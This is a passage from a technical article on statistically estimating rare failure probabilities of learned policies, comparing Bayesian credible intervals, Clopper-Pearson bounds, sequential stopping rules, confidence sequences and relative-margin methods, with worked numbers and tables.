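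The conference version of the same work, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2010), reported a much larger advantage of two to three orders of magnitude. It gives the same run counts for the Bayesian algorithm but 211,933 runs for the competing method, a number that matches the weaker inequality Hérault and colleagues used. The 2013 version replaced this baseline and reduced the claim to "up to two orders of magnitude".

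The results for the most reliable system come from tests with no failures. Both run counts in the table, 227 and 341, are exactly those at which the algorithm stops if no run fails, as are the 43 and 65 runs that the paper reports for ε = 0.05. In these four tests, the estimated failure probability ranged from 0.022 after 43 runs to 0.003 after 341. The estimates differ only because the tests had different lengths, since with a uniform prior the posterior mean after n runs without failure is 1/(n + 2).

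Zuliani and colleagues also replaced the simulator with a biased coin and averaged the number of tosses over 100 repetitions. For 99% intervals with ε = 0.01, the averages were 16,582 for p = 0.5, 738 for p = 0.01, 660 for p = 0.99 and 240 for p = 0.001. With a uniform prior the algorithm treats heads and tails alike, so the difference between 738 and 660 is due to chance and indicates how precise the averages are.

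### A test without crashes

After n clean drives, the uniform prior gives a posterior with parameters 1 and n + 1, and

P(p ≤ u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(n+1).

Setting u = 0.01 and requiring 95% posterior probability gives n + 1 ≥ 298.07, so the tester needs 298 clean drives. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound needs 299. *Bayesian Verification under Model Uncertainty* (2017) describes a rule of this kind that ends the test once enough posterior probability lies on one side of the required value.

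The estimation algorithm stops much sooner, after 148 clean drives when ε = 0.01. The posterior mean falls below 0.01 after 99 clean drives, and from then on the algorithm uses the interval from 0 to 0.02, because it shifts the interval upwards instead of cutting it off at 0. This interval holds more than 95% of the posterior once 0.98^(n+1) is below 0.05, which first happens at n = 148. The tester can then conclude only that p is probably below 0.02. To show that p is below 0.01, the tester has to set ε = 0.005, which again takes 298 clean drives.

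The shift also allows a margin of error larger than the permitted 0.01. After 148 clean drives, the posterior mean is 0.0067, which is 0.0133 below the upper end of the interval. If the algorithm instead cut the interval off at 0 and kept the upper end at p̂ + ε, it would need 197 clean drives.

### How much the prior matters

The table shows how many clean drives it takes to reach a 95% posterior probability that p is below 0.01. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 1/2, is another standard choice for testers who want a prior that carries little information.

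| Prior (a, b) | P(p < 0.01) before testing | Clean drives needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 1% | 298 |
| Jeffreys (½, ½) | 6.4% | 191 |
| Optimistic (1, 100) | 63% | 199 |
| Very optimistic (1, 299) | 95% | 0 |
| Pessimistic (5, 95) | 0.3% | 814 |

A sound method with a fixed n needs at least 299 clean runs, so any smaller number in the table relies partly on the prior. Even between two priors meant to carry little information, the required number of runs differs by more than a hundred.

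Zuliani and colleagues reply that simulated runs are easy to generate, that a uniform prior works well in practice, and that enough data will outweigh even a rather wrong prior. The exception is a prior that gives some values zero probability, since no data can raise that probability above zero. Their reply holds if the tester keeps sampling. Suppose p is 0.02 and the tester starts from the very optimistic prior. After 300 drives with six crashes, the posterior probability that p is below 0.01 has dropped from 95% to about 40%. But a tester who stops when that probability reaches 95% would never start those drives, because the prior already meets the threshold. Tests for rare failures often end after a few hundred clean runs, which is too few to outweigh a strong prior.

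A good prior can save runs, but it requires some prior knowledge of the probability. Zuliani and colleagues used priors concentrated around the true probability in one set of experiments and reduced the length of one test from 710 runs to 255. They obtained these priors by running their estimation algorithm, and the 255 runs do not include the runs it used. For a learned policy, the natural source of a prior would be tests of an earlier version, but retraining may change p.

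The prior also affects the point estimate. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), which uses Beta posteriors to track how reliably AI agents perform particular skills, notes that the plain success rate can be a better estimate near 0 or 1 if the prior fits badly. With p = 0.001, 50 drives and a uniform prior, the posterior mean is about 0.02 on average, and its mean squared error is roughly 19 times that of the observed rate x/n.

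### A Bayesian threshold test

In 2009, Jha, Clarke and colleagues introduced a sequential test of whether p is below a limit θ. It uses the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results if p is below θ divided by their probability if p is above θ. Each probability is an average over the prior on that side of the limit. The tester accepts the policy once the factor exceeds a chosen number T and rejects it once the factor falls below 1/T. Unlike the SPRT, the test needs no indifference region.

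Zuliani and colleagues prove, with an argument like Wald's, that each type of error has a probability of at most 1/T. But this probability is also an average over the prior. They report that with T = 1,000 (a stated error of at most 0.001) and a uniform prior on each side of the limit, the most reliable fuel controller passed a limit of 0.01 after 239 runs, which is again the number for a test without failures. A controller with p barely above 0.01 breaks the limit, but it would still complete 239 clean runs and pass about 9% of the time. The theorem still holds because the uniform prior spreads its weight over all values from 0.01 to 1, and a controller that fails in 10% or 50% of its runs almost never completes 239 clean ones, which keeps the average error small.

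### What the credible interval guarantees

The estimation algorithm has a similar average guarantee. Whenever it stops, the posterior probability that p lies outside the interval is below δ. If a tester repeated the procedure many times, with p drawn from the prior each time, the fraction of intervals that do not contain p would be below δ.

Zuliani and colleagues give a different error bound, δπ/((1 − δ)(1 − π)), where π is the prior probability of the reported interval. With a uniform prior, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, π is 0.02 and the bound is about 0.001, roughly a fiftieth of 5%. This bound applies to one interval that the tester names in advance, and limits the probability that the algorithm reports that interval when p lies outside it. The algorithm can report many different intervals, and their error probabilities add up, so a tester should rely on the 5%.

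Frequentists object that coverage averaged over the prior doesn't guarantee coverage at the actual p. Jegourel and colleagues prefer frequentist methods because Bayesian ones need a prior based on earlier experiments and knowledge. Bayesians reply that coverage at every p describes imagined repetitions of the test, while the tester has one set of results and wants to know what it implies about one policy. Zuliani and colleagues add that credible and confidence intervals agree for large samples, and that credible intervals with weak priors usually have good coverage even for small samples.

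Bayesian and frequentist intervals both give correct statements, but about different quantities. The posterior probability is more useful if a team has a well-founded prior and only has to convince itself. If the team has to convince a regulator who does not share that prior, a guarantee that holds for every value of p avoids a dispute over the prior.

### Coverage near zero

The claim of good coverage can be checked by direct calculation, at least when n is fixed. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the Jeffreys interval, which leaves δ/2 of the posterior probability beyond each end. Averaged over all p, its coverage is very close to the nominal level even for small n. They recommend the Jeffreys or Wilson interval for up to 40 runs, and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires coverage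 of at least 1 − δ for every p.

Brown and colleagues also found a deep drop in the Jeffreys interval's coverage near p = 0, with a matching one near 1. The drop near 0 occurs because the upper limit after a clean test is too low. With 50 clean runs, the 95% interval ends at 0.0488. A policy with a crash probability of p = 0.049 has a clean test about 8% of the time, and the interval then lies entirely below the true value. To correct this, they replace the upper limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n). They also set the lower limit after a single failure to 0.

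A calculation for 50 runs and 95% intervals gives these coverages:

| Interval | p = 0.5 | p = 0.049 | p = 0.0047 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 93.5% | 96.5% | 79.0% | 90.5% |
| Jeffreys | 93.5% | 88.4% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Modified Jeffreys | 93.5% | 96.5% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 96.7% | 98.9% | 97.7% | 99.5% |

All the Bayesian intervals here start at 0 after a test with no failures, as Brown and colleagues define theirs. Without this rule, the intervals would leave out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, and their coverage would fall almost to zero for very small p.

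The uniform prior does worst at p = 0.0047, where a single crash puts the lower limit above p, so the interval overstates the crash probability, as Wilson's does near 0. When the Jeffreys interval errs at p = 0.049, it mostly understates the crash probability. A one-sided test shows the danger of understating it more clearly. With the Jeffreys prior, a tester can declare p below 0.01 after 191 clean drives, but a policy with p = 0.01 completes 191 clean drives about 15% of the time. With the uniform prior, the tester needs 298 clean drives, which the same policy completes 5.0% of the time.

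Intervals from the uniform and Jeffreys priors lie inside the Clopper-Pearson interval if all three leave δ/2 in each tail. Clopper-Pearson's upper limit matches that from a prior with a = 1 and b = 0, and its lower limit matches that from a prior with a = 0 and b = 1, so each limit corresponds to a more cautious prior than the uniform or Jeffreys. These comparisons assume a fixed n, and a Bayesian rule that uses the data to decide when to stop can have even lower coverage than it would with n fixed.

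### Beta posteriors for learned policies

Robotics researchers have begun to report Beta posteriors for trained policies, mainly to compare success rates. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the large behavior model team at Toyota Research Institute tested robot arms on tasks such as coring an apple and setting a breakfast tray. They planned 50 runs on real robots or 200 in simulation for each policy, task and test condition, and plotted the posterior of the success rate under a uniform prior.

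The team aimed for tasks with success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. With 25 successes in 50 runs, the 95% credible interval still runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. Such samples are also far too small to verify a strict safety limit. Even if all 50 real runs succeeded, the 95% upper limit for the failure probability would be 5.7%. If all 200 simulated runs succeeded, it would be 1.5%.

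Each of the team's posteriors describes one trained checkpoint and leaves out the randomness of training. *WarmPrior* (2026) pools 200 runs from each of three training seeds into one 600-run posterior, and warns that this treats three different policies as if they had one success rate. If two of the policies never fail and the third fails in 3% of its runs, the pooled failure probability is 1%, a third of the worst policy's. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) also pools runs across tasks, so a low average failure rate can hide a task on which the robot often fails.

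Other papers use the posterior during training to decide which further runs are worth doing. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) updates a Beta distribution after each success or failure. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) considers groups of k attempts at one prompt, which are useful for training only if they include both successes and failures. If the first n attempts have all failed, a uniform prior gives a probability of (k − n)/(k + 1) that at least one of the remaining attempts succeeds.

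With a uniform prior, after 298 drives without a crash, there is a 95% probability that the crash probability p per drive is below 0.01. However, the probability that the next 298 drives will also be free of crashes is only about 50%.

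## Whether repeated looks at the data break the guarantee

Suppose a tester plans 299 drives, which is enough to show at δ = 0.05 that p is below 0.01 if none ends in a crash. One drive ends in a crash, so the tester extends the test to 473 drives, the number a fixed plan needs when it tolerates one crash, and then to 628 after a second crash. Each plan, used alone, passes a policy with p = 0.01 at most 5% of the time, but together they give the policy three chances to pass. It passes at 299 drives in 4.95% of tests, at 473 in another 2.60% and at 628 in another 1.79%. The total is about 9.3%, almost twice the permitted 5%.

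More extensions make this worse. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the share of drives that end in a crash keeps straying from p by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n, however long the test lasts. A tester who keeps extending the test will therefore eventually pass a policy with p = 0.01, although this could take an extremely large number of drives. Kueffner and colleagues prove a general version for the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson. For small enough δ, there is a value of p for which an endless series of such intervals is certain to exclude p at some point.

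### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Some testers recompute the interval after every run and stop once its half-width is at most ε. This rule is more common than testing until the policy passes, which few set out to do. It seems harmless because the tester is waiting for precision and has no preferred answer.

Checking the interval after each run and stopping once it is narrow enough is harmless with Hoeffding's interval. Its width depends only on the number of runs, n (unless the tester cuts the interval off at 0 or 1), so the test always stops at the same n, as if n had been fixed in advance. The widths of the Wald and Clopper-Pearson intervals also depend on the number of crashes. When failures are rare, fewer crashes make these intervals narrower, so the test stops soonest when the policy has, by chance, crashed less often than expected.

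Jegourel and colleagues ran the Clopper-Pearson version 200 times with p = 0.02, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The tests took between 661 and 1,434 runs, and the estimates ranged from 0.007 to 0.029. The shortest test gave the lowest estimate and the longest gave the highest, because under this rule the number of crashes determines when the test stops.

The version with the Wald interval goes back to Chow and Robbins, who proved in 1965 that its coverage approaches 1 − δ as ε approaches 0. When ε is very small, the test is long and its length varies little relative to the average. The theorem does not guarantee the coverage at any particular ε. Applied literally, the rule stops after a single drive, because the Wald interval then has zero width, so a usable version needs a minimum number of runs or a similar correction.

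Budde and colleagues calculated the exact coverage of both versions, as they did for Chen's rule, with ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence. Each version's coverage falls below 90% for some values of p.

The Clopper-Pearson version shows why. With these settings it stops once the interval is no wider than 0.1. Suppose p is 0.105. The test then produces an interval that lies entirely below p in three cases:

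| Crashes | Test stops after | Upper limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 runs | 0.0981 | 4.0% |
| 1 | 45 runs | 0.1011 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 58 runs | 0.1046 | 1.9% |

These add up to 8.2%, while a Clopper-Pearson interval at a fixed n would err on this side at most 5% of the time. A normal approximation gives about 3.5% for intervals that lie entirely above p, so coverage is about 88%. The shortfall is small, but most of the errors make the policy look safer than it is.

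### What 200 repetitions can show

The same experiment by Jegourel and colleagues is too small to confirm the problem. At p = 0.02, 188 of 200 estimates (94%) were within the margin, although the requirement was 95%. If the true success rate were exactly 95%, a result of 188 or fewer would occur about 30% of the time. A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate runs from about 0.90 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with both a sound procedure and a clearly unsound one.

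The lowest measured success rate was 92%, at p = 0.3 and ε = 0.02. This is weaker evidence of a true rate below 95% than it would be alone, because the experiments covered 14 combinations of p and ε at δ = 0.05. A procedure with a 95% success rate does this badly less than 5% of the time at any one combination, but if the rate were 95% at all 14, nearly half of such studies would still have at least one result this low.

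They also object that some estimates missed p by more than 1.25 times the permitted margin. A sound procedure that used its full 5% error allowance would also produce such misses, in about three of every 200 estimates if the errors were normally distributed. The evidence against the rule comes from the exact calculations, which have no sampling noise.

### The Massart algorithm

The 2017 Massart algorithm also recomputes a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run. Jegourel and colleagues argue that it is correct because the error probabilities of the interval and the estimate add up to at most δ for any pair of x and n. But the results determine n, which leaves two gaps. First, each interval has a permitted error of δ′, but the algorithm computes hundreds or thousands of them, and any one could end the test too early. Second, the Massart bound limits the error of the estimate at a fixed n,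 and does not directly cover an n that depends on that estimate. Jegourel and colleagues describe this kind of problem in their appendix for the simpler rule, whose interval can shrink too fast after a long streak of identical results.

Budde and colleagues nevertheless class the Massart scheme as a sound two-step method. That description fits a procedure with a pilot sample and a separate second sample. The 2017 pseudocode instead uses the same runs for the interval and the estimate, so their classification doesn't show that the pseudocode is sound.

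The algorithm's guarantee probably holds in practice. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and δ′ = 0.025, the theorem's formula requires at least 778 runs, even for a test without crashes. The estimate at that point would be 0, which is off by more than 0.01 only if the policy's true p is above 0.01, and such a policy completes 778 runs without a crash less than 0.05% of the time. The Massart bound is also loose enough to absorb some error from repeated looks. This gives reason to expect good coverage but doesn't prove it.

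### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for repeated looks. The probability of a particular sequence of results with x crashes in n drives is pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. If the decision to stop depends only on those results, it adds no factor containing p. Bayes' theorem then gives the same posterior whether the tester planned n drives or checked the results after every drive and stopped at n. A tester with a uniform prior who has seen 298 drives without a crash can assign 95% probability to p < 0.01 under either plan.

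The average guarantee of a Bayesian test also holds under repeated looks at the data. Among policies that are drawn from the prior and pass the test, at least 95% have p below 0.01.

For a policy with p = 0.01, however, the chance of passing grows with each look. With the uniform prior, the posterior reaches 95% after 298 drives with no crashes, 472 with one crash or 627 with two. Each of these points comes one drive earlier than in the exact binomial calculation. The policy passes at one of them about 9.4% of the time. If the test can continue forever, the policy passes with probability 1.

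The average error stays low because a uniform prior gives almost no weight to values of p so close to 0.01. But developers often improve a policy until it seems just good enough to meet the limit, so the policies submitted for a safety test may cluster around it. In that case, the uniform prior describes them poorly, and the average guarantee no longer applies to them. A frequentist wants a bound on the error at every p under the actual stopping rule, which the posterior doesn't provide.

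### Reducing δ in advance

One frequentist fix is to still stop when the interval is narrow enough, but to use a higher confidence level at every look. In 2010, Frey showed how to calculate an error probability δ*, smaller than δ, so that using confidence level 1 − δ* for every interval gives the whole procedure coverage of at least 1 − δ. The calculation counts the sequences of results that lead to each stopping point, so it accounts for the exact stopping rule and uses nearly all of the allowed error probability δ.

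Finding δ* takes a lot of computation. Jegourel and colleagues could not obtain it for any ε below 0.1, because the counts exceeded 10³⁰⁹ and the recursion took too long. They then ran their experiments with the uncorrected rule, δ* = δ. Storing probabilities instead of counts could avoid the overflow, but the running time is harder to reduce. With ε = 0.01, a test can last about 9,700 runs, which allows up to 47 million combinations of x and n, and the program has to go through them again for each trial value of δ* and for many values of p. Budde and colleagues consider the method very hard to use even for tests of 100 to 1,000 runs.

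A cruder repair, which works without that calculation, is to schedule the looks and give each one a share of δ. The probability that any of the intervals is wrong is then at most the sum of the shares. With δ = 0.05 split equally over ten looks, each gets 0.005, and a one-sided bound falls below 0.01 after 528 clean drives. If the looks come after every 100 drives, the tester can stop at the sixth look, after 600 drives. The tester can also report the overlap of all the intervals so far, because they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

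If the number of looks has no limit, the shares must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within δ, but not too fast. Suppose a tester looks after every 50 drives and gives the i-th look δ/2ⁱ. After i looks without a crash, the upper bound is

1 − (δ/2ⁱ)^(1/(50i)),

which approaches 0.0138 from above as i grows. The tester could never show that p is below 0.01, even after a million clean drives. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens with every standard interval if the looks are evenly spaced and the shares fall exponentially. Shares proportional to 1/i² avoid the problem. With these, a tester can look after every single drive and needs about 1,845 clean drives to get the bound below 0.01.

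### A confidence sequence from a Beta distribution

The interval after 501 drives uses almost the same data as the interval after 500, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Adding up separate error probabilities ignores this dependence. A confidence sequence can take it into account and so lose less precision.

Kueffner and colleagues construct one from a likelihood ratio. For a candidate value q of the failure probability, let

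M(q) = ∫ uˣ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ˣ w(u) du / (qˣ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ˣ),

where w is the density of a Beta distribution and u runs from 0 to 1. The denominator is the probability of the results if p = q. The numerator is their average probability over the values of p that w considers plausible. Before the first run M(q) is 1, and a large value is evidence against q.

Suppose that q is the true failure probability. From the results so far, the averaged model in the numerator gives some probability m to a crash in the next run; with a uniform w, it is (x + 1)/(n + 2). A crash multiplies M(q) by m/q, and a clean run multiplies it by (1 − m)/(1 − q). The average factor is

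q · m/q + (1 − q) · (1 − m)/(1 − q) = 1.

On average, then, M(q) neither grows nor shrinks, whatever has happened before. A process with this property is called a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If we freeze M(q) when it first reaches 1/δ, the frozen process still has mean 1 after any number of runs, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it has reached 1/δ by then is at most δ. This bound is the same for any number of runs, so it also holds for a test that never ends.

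After each run, the tester keeps every q with M(q) below 1/δ. The true p drops out only if M(p) reaches 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, p stays in the set at every look. The set is an interval around x/n, and a program can find its ends by bisection.

With a uniform w, the integral equals 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of ways to arrange x crashes among n runs. The tester then keeps q if the binomial probability of exactly x crashes in n runs, calculated with p = q, is greater than δ/(n + 1).

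For a test without crashes, this means that the upper bound falls below 0.01 once (n + 1) · 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, which first happens at n = 984. The table compares the sequence with a one-sided bound at a single planned look:

| Crashes seen | One planned look | Any look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 984 |
| 1 | 473 | 1,262 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,498 |

The relative increase in drives shrinks as the number of crashes rises. A tester who has one crash after 984 drives can continue to 1,262. A tester on the 299-drive plan who has one crash has failed the test and has no valid way to extend it.

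After 20 crashes in 1,000 drives, the sequence gives an interval from about 0.007 to 0.042, compared with 0.012 to 0.031 for Clopper-Pearson. A tester who wants to estimate p to within 0.01 can stop once the interval is no wider than 0.02. This takes about 3,200 drives if p is 0.02, which is a third as many as the fixed Clopper-Pearson plan, but about 40,000 if p is 1/2, which is four times as many as that plan.

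The choice of w resembles a Bayesian prior and affects the length of the test in a similar way. These are the numbers of clean drives needed to get the bound below 0.01 at any look:

| Weights w | Clean drives |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 984 |
| Jeffreys (½, ½) | 680 |
| All on p = 0.005 | 595 |
| Beta (1, 100) | 472 |
| All on p = 0 | 299 |

The two rows with a single value aren't Beta distributions, but the proof works for any weights. Putting all the weight on 0.005 gives the likelihood ratio of the SPRT, a test designed for looking at the data after every run. Putting it all on 0 gives the plan with 299 clean drives, because a single crash sets M(q) to zero permanently.

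In a Bayesian test, a badly chosen prior can lead the tester to pass an unsafe policy. In a confidence sequence, a bad choice of the weights w only makes the test longer, because M(q) is a martingale whether or not w is right. With the Beta(1, 100) prior, the Bayesian tester stopped after 199 clean drives. A confidence sequence with the same weights needs 472 clean drives, and its error probability is at most 5% for every p.

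This much protection is also necessary if testing can stop under any rule. Kueffner and colleagues show that a series of intervals is valid under every possible stopping rule only if it is valid at all looks at once. One possible rule is to stop at the first interval that excludes p. A tester would have to know p to follow this rule, but a guarantee for every rule must cover it. Frey's method can be less conservative because it protects against a single, known rule.

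### Closing the gaps in the Massart algorithm

Ville's inequality also deals with both gaps in the Massart algorithm. The proof of the Massart bound uses the quantity e^(s(x − np) − nL(s)), where s depends only on p and ε, and this too is a martingale that starts at 1. If the estimate is too high by ε or more after n runs, the quantity is at least e^(nD), where e^(−nD) is the Massart bound for n runs. So the probability that the estimate is too high by ε or more at any time from run m onwards is at most e^(−mD), the same as the bound for run m alone. The same argument applies to estimates that are too low. The tester can therefore stop at a random time from run m onwards and keep the error bound for run m.

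A confidence sequence with error probability δ′ can replace the Clopper-Pearson intervals. If the sequence always contains the true probability p, the algorithm cannot stop before the number of runs that the Massart bound requires for p. With this replacement, the total error is at most δ, provided that the tester also calculates the maximum number of runs from δ − δ′ instead of δ.

The correction adds few drives. With δ′ = 0.01, uniform weights and crashes in 2% of drives, the corrected algorithm stops after about 2,800 drives, compared with about 2,590 for the theorem's original formula with δ′ = 0.025. Its maximum is 19,561 drives, whereas the confidence sequence alone requires 40,000 at p = 1/2. A two-stage test with exact binomial calculations takes fewer drives, about 2,400 at p = 0.02, but lets the tester adjust the plan only once.

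### Repeated looks at an unknown MDP

Kueffner and colleagues developed their sequences, published in June 2026, for the harder problem of estimating the highest probability with which any policy could reach a goal in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. In each round, the standard approach turns its intervals for the transition probabilities into a range for that highest probability, and collects more samples if the range is too wide.

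Kueffner and colleagues found that six earlier papers use the full δ in every round. The proofs show that each round's intervals are reliable on their own, then apply this result to the last round, even though the algorithm selects that round because its range is narrow. Hoeffding's interval doesn't remove the problem, since the width of the final range depends on many estimates and on how often the algorithm has sampled each transition. They could not find a case in which the existing programs reliably fail with Hoeffding's bound, because the bound is so conservative. The flaw invalidates the proofs, but the published results may still be correct.

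The only earlier method they consider sound, published by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger in 2019, gives the i-th round a share of δ that halves each time. Its original program didn't divide δ properly, so they wrote a corrected version and compared it with 19 others. They ran each method ten times per model and scored it by how many times as many samples it needed as the best method for that model, averaged geometrically. The scores of six methods show where the improvement comes from:

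| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Corrected 2019 method | 50 |
| Shorter first rounds and guided sampling | 22 |
| Shares of δ proportional to 1/i² | 6.8 |
| Estimates updated after every sample | 3.3 |
| Beta-based sequence in place of Hoeffding's bound | 1.5 |
| Direct test of the value of an action | 1.3 |

According to the abstract, the new implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. That figure is the 2019 method's score relative to whichever method did best on each model. Against the best single method, which has a score of 1.3, the factor is about 38. The scores also depend on conventions, such as counting a run that exceeded the 120-second limit as twice the worst result.

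Someone testing whole drives with one fixed policy can't get most of this saving, because the better schedule for the rounds, the guided choice of actions and the direct test of an action's value all concern the search through an unknown MDP. The only step with a direct counterpart for a single crash probability is replacing Hoeffding's bound with the Beta-based sequence, which reduced the score from 3.3 to 1.5, a factor of 2.2. Checking the sequence after every drive takes almost no time, since even the unoptimised program by Kueffner and colleagues handles thousands of updates per second.

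## Which precision to ask for when failures are rare

A confidence sequence lets the tester stop at any time without losing the guarantee, but the tester still has to decide how precise the estimate should be. A margin of ε = 0.01 is usable for a policy that crashes in 2% of its drives. It is almost meaningless for a policy with crash probability p = 0.0001, because an estimate of 0 made without any test drives would already be within the margin. For a fleet that makes a million drives a year, p = 0.0001 means about 100 crashes, but an estimate of 0.0001 with a margin of 0.01 allows for anywhere from 0 to 10,100.

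The alternative is a relative margin r, which requires |p̂ − p| ≤ rp. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.0001, the estimate has to lie between 0.00009 and 0.00011.

### How the two margins scale

The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), and in a large sample about 95% of estimates lie within 1.96 standard deviations of p. Setting that distance equal to ε gives

n ≈ 3.84 · p(1 − p)/ε²,

which falls towards 0 along with p. Setting it equal to rp gives

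n ≈ 3.84 · (1 − p)/(r²p),

which grows as 1/p. The expected number of failures, np, is then about 3.84/r² for every small p, or 384 for a 10% margin. Relative precision therefore depends on how many failures the tester sees, and rare failures only make them slower to collect.

The Massart bound gives the same pattern with a proof. Replacing ε with rp turns it into

n ≥ (2 ln(2/δ)/(r²p)) · (1 + r/3)(1 − p(1 + r/3)).

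The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that the tester knows p:

| p | Absolute 0.01, Massart | Relative 10%, Massart | Relative 10%, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,836 | 6,836 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 971 | 75,450 | 1,844,440 |
| 0.0001 | 253 | 7,622,897 | 18.4 billion |

Hoeffding's bound ignores the variance, so the number of runs it requires grows as 1/p². At ten seconds per drive, 7.6 million drives take almost two and a half years on one machine, or about nine days on a hundred.

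A better method can reduce the constant factor, but the number of runs needed still grows as failures become rarer. Mnih (2008), in *Efficient Stopping Rules*, describes a lower bound by Dagum and co-authors on the number of runs for any method that meets a relative margin r with probability at least 1 − δ for all quantities between 0 and 1. For a yes/no outcome with small probability p, the bound is proportional to ln(2/δ)/(r²p).

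No number of runs fixed in advance can keep the relative error small for every failure probability p. A policy with p = 0.01/n completes all n runs without a failure about 99% of the time. The estimate is then 0, a relative error of 100%. In relative-error methods, the number of runs therefore has to depend on the results.

### Stopping after a set number of failures

The simplest such method is a rule by Watanabe (2005), in *Sequential sampling techniques for algorithmic learning theory*. As Jegourel and colleagues state it, the tester continues until the number of failures exceeds

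3(1 + r) ln(2/δ)/r².

For r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,217 failures. The rule works without knowledge of p because the number of runs needed to see k failures has a relative spread of at most 1/√k, whatever p is. That number is the sum of k separate waits, each with mean 1/p, so it has mean k/p and standard deviation √(k(1 − p))/p. By this calculation, about 384 failures would be enough for a 10% margin. The rule collects about three times as many so that its guarantee can be proved.

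Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) measure precision by the mean squared relative error and show that stopping after a set number of failures is close to optimal for small margins. In the worst case, which they find by letting p approach 0, no method valid for every p can take substantially fewer runs.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a policy for a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, with a failure rate of about 0.00036. At that rate, it takes about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100. With 100 failures, the relative margin is still about 20% at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 10% would take more than a million runs.

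### The three-step algorithm and the Massart version

Dagum and co-authors published an earlier method in 2000 for any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a damage score. Mnih gives its steps:

1. Sample until the total passes a set limit, which gives a coarse estimate of the mean. For r = 0.1, the coarse margin is about 32%.
2. Take new runs in pairs to estimate the variance. Half the squared difference between two independent runs equals the variance on average.
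3. Calculate the final number of runs from the coarse mean and the variance, and average that many runs.

The number of runs the algorithm needs is at most a constant times the lower bound, but the constant is large. For r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the allowances for errors in the first two steps make the final step almost five times as long. The second step is useful for damage scores, whose variance can be very small, but for a yes/no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), so the coarse estimate of p already determines it. The first step's stopping rule, applied directly with the full precision, would end after 1,167 failures, slightly fewer than Watanabe's rule needs.

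Jegourel and colleagues adapted their sequential Massart algorithm to relative margins. After each run, the tester computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p and uses it in the relative Massart bound to update the required number of runs. Using the lower limit is cautious because a smaller p requires more runs. If no run has failed, the lower limit is 0 and the required number is infinite. The tester therefore sets a cut-off p_min, which caps the length of the test. With a cut-off of 0.00001 and r = 0.1, the cap is about 76 million runs.

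If the final estimate is below the cut-off p_min, the algorithm reports only that p is below p_min. That claim is slightly too strong, because a policy with p barely above p_min produces an estimate below it about half the time. The relative margin supports only the claim that p is below p_min/(1 − r), which is 11% above p_min for r = 0.1. The algorithm also recomputes its interval after every run, so its proof has the same gaps as the absolute version's.

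Jegourel and colleagues ran each method 200 times with r = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The average numbers of runs were:

| p | Three-step | Set number of failures | Massart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,412 | 2,439 | 991 |
| 0.1 | 52,432 | 12,207 | 8,208 |
| 0.01 | 570,763 | 122,029 | 88,838 |
| 0.001 | 5,787,456 | 1,218,779 | 895,496 |

The Massart results for the two smallest values of p use the approximate Agresti-Coull interval, so they lack a full guarantee. The other Massart averages are a little low. At p = 0.1, the theorem's formula gives about 8,700 runs, but the published average is 8,208, which is consistent with the same sign error that shortened the absolute tests.

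They also compared the Massart version with the three-step algorithm on three standard models, averaging five tests of each:

| Model | p | r | δ | Three-step | Massart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two queues in a row | 0.155 | 5% | 0.001 | 194,553 | 37,558 | 5.18 |
| Polling server | 0.541 | 1% | 0.01 | 379,585 | 103,995 | 3.65 |
| Workstation cluster | 0.000516 | 20% | 0.05 | 4,246,711 | 471,856 | 9 |

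The gains are large partly because the three-step algorithm is a weak baseline. Watanabe's rule would take about 62,000, 297,000 and 645,000 runs on these models, which reduces the gains to about 1.6, 2.9 and 1.4. When failures are rare, a tester who prefers a rule that fits in one line of code therefore loses little efficiency.

### The workstation cluster

The cluster model shows how absolute and relative margins are connected. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, the absolute Massart algorithm took 462,077 runs on average. The Okamoto bound requires 184,443,973, about 399 times as many.

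Most of this saving comes from the variance, which is about 485 times smaller than the 0.25 that the Okamoto bound assumes. The event, a drop in service quality, would occur about 95,000 times in 184 million runs, and the estimate would usually be within 0.0000033 of p, thirty times closer than the tester asked for. The event occurs about 238 times in 462,077 runs.

An absolute margin of 0.0001 is about 19% of p here, nearly the same precision as the 20% relative margin in the table, so the run counts are almost equal, at 462,077 and 471,856. But a tester has to know the approximate size of p to choose 0.0001. If p were 0.00001, the same margin would be ten times p. With a relative margin, the tester doesn't need to know the size of p, but can't say beforehand how long the test will take.

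### When an upper bound is enough

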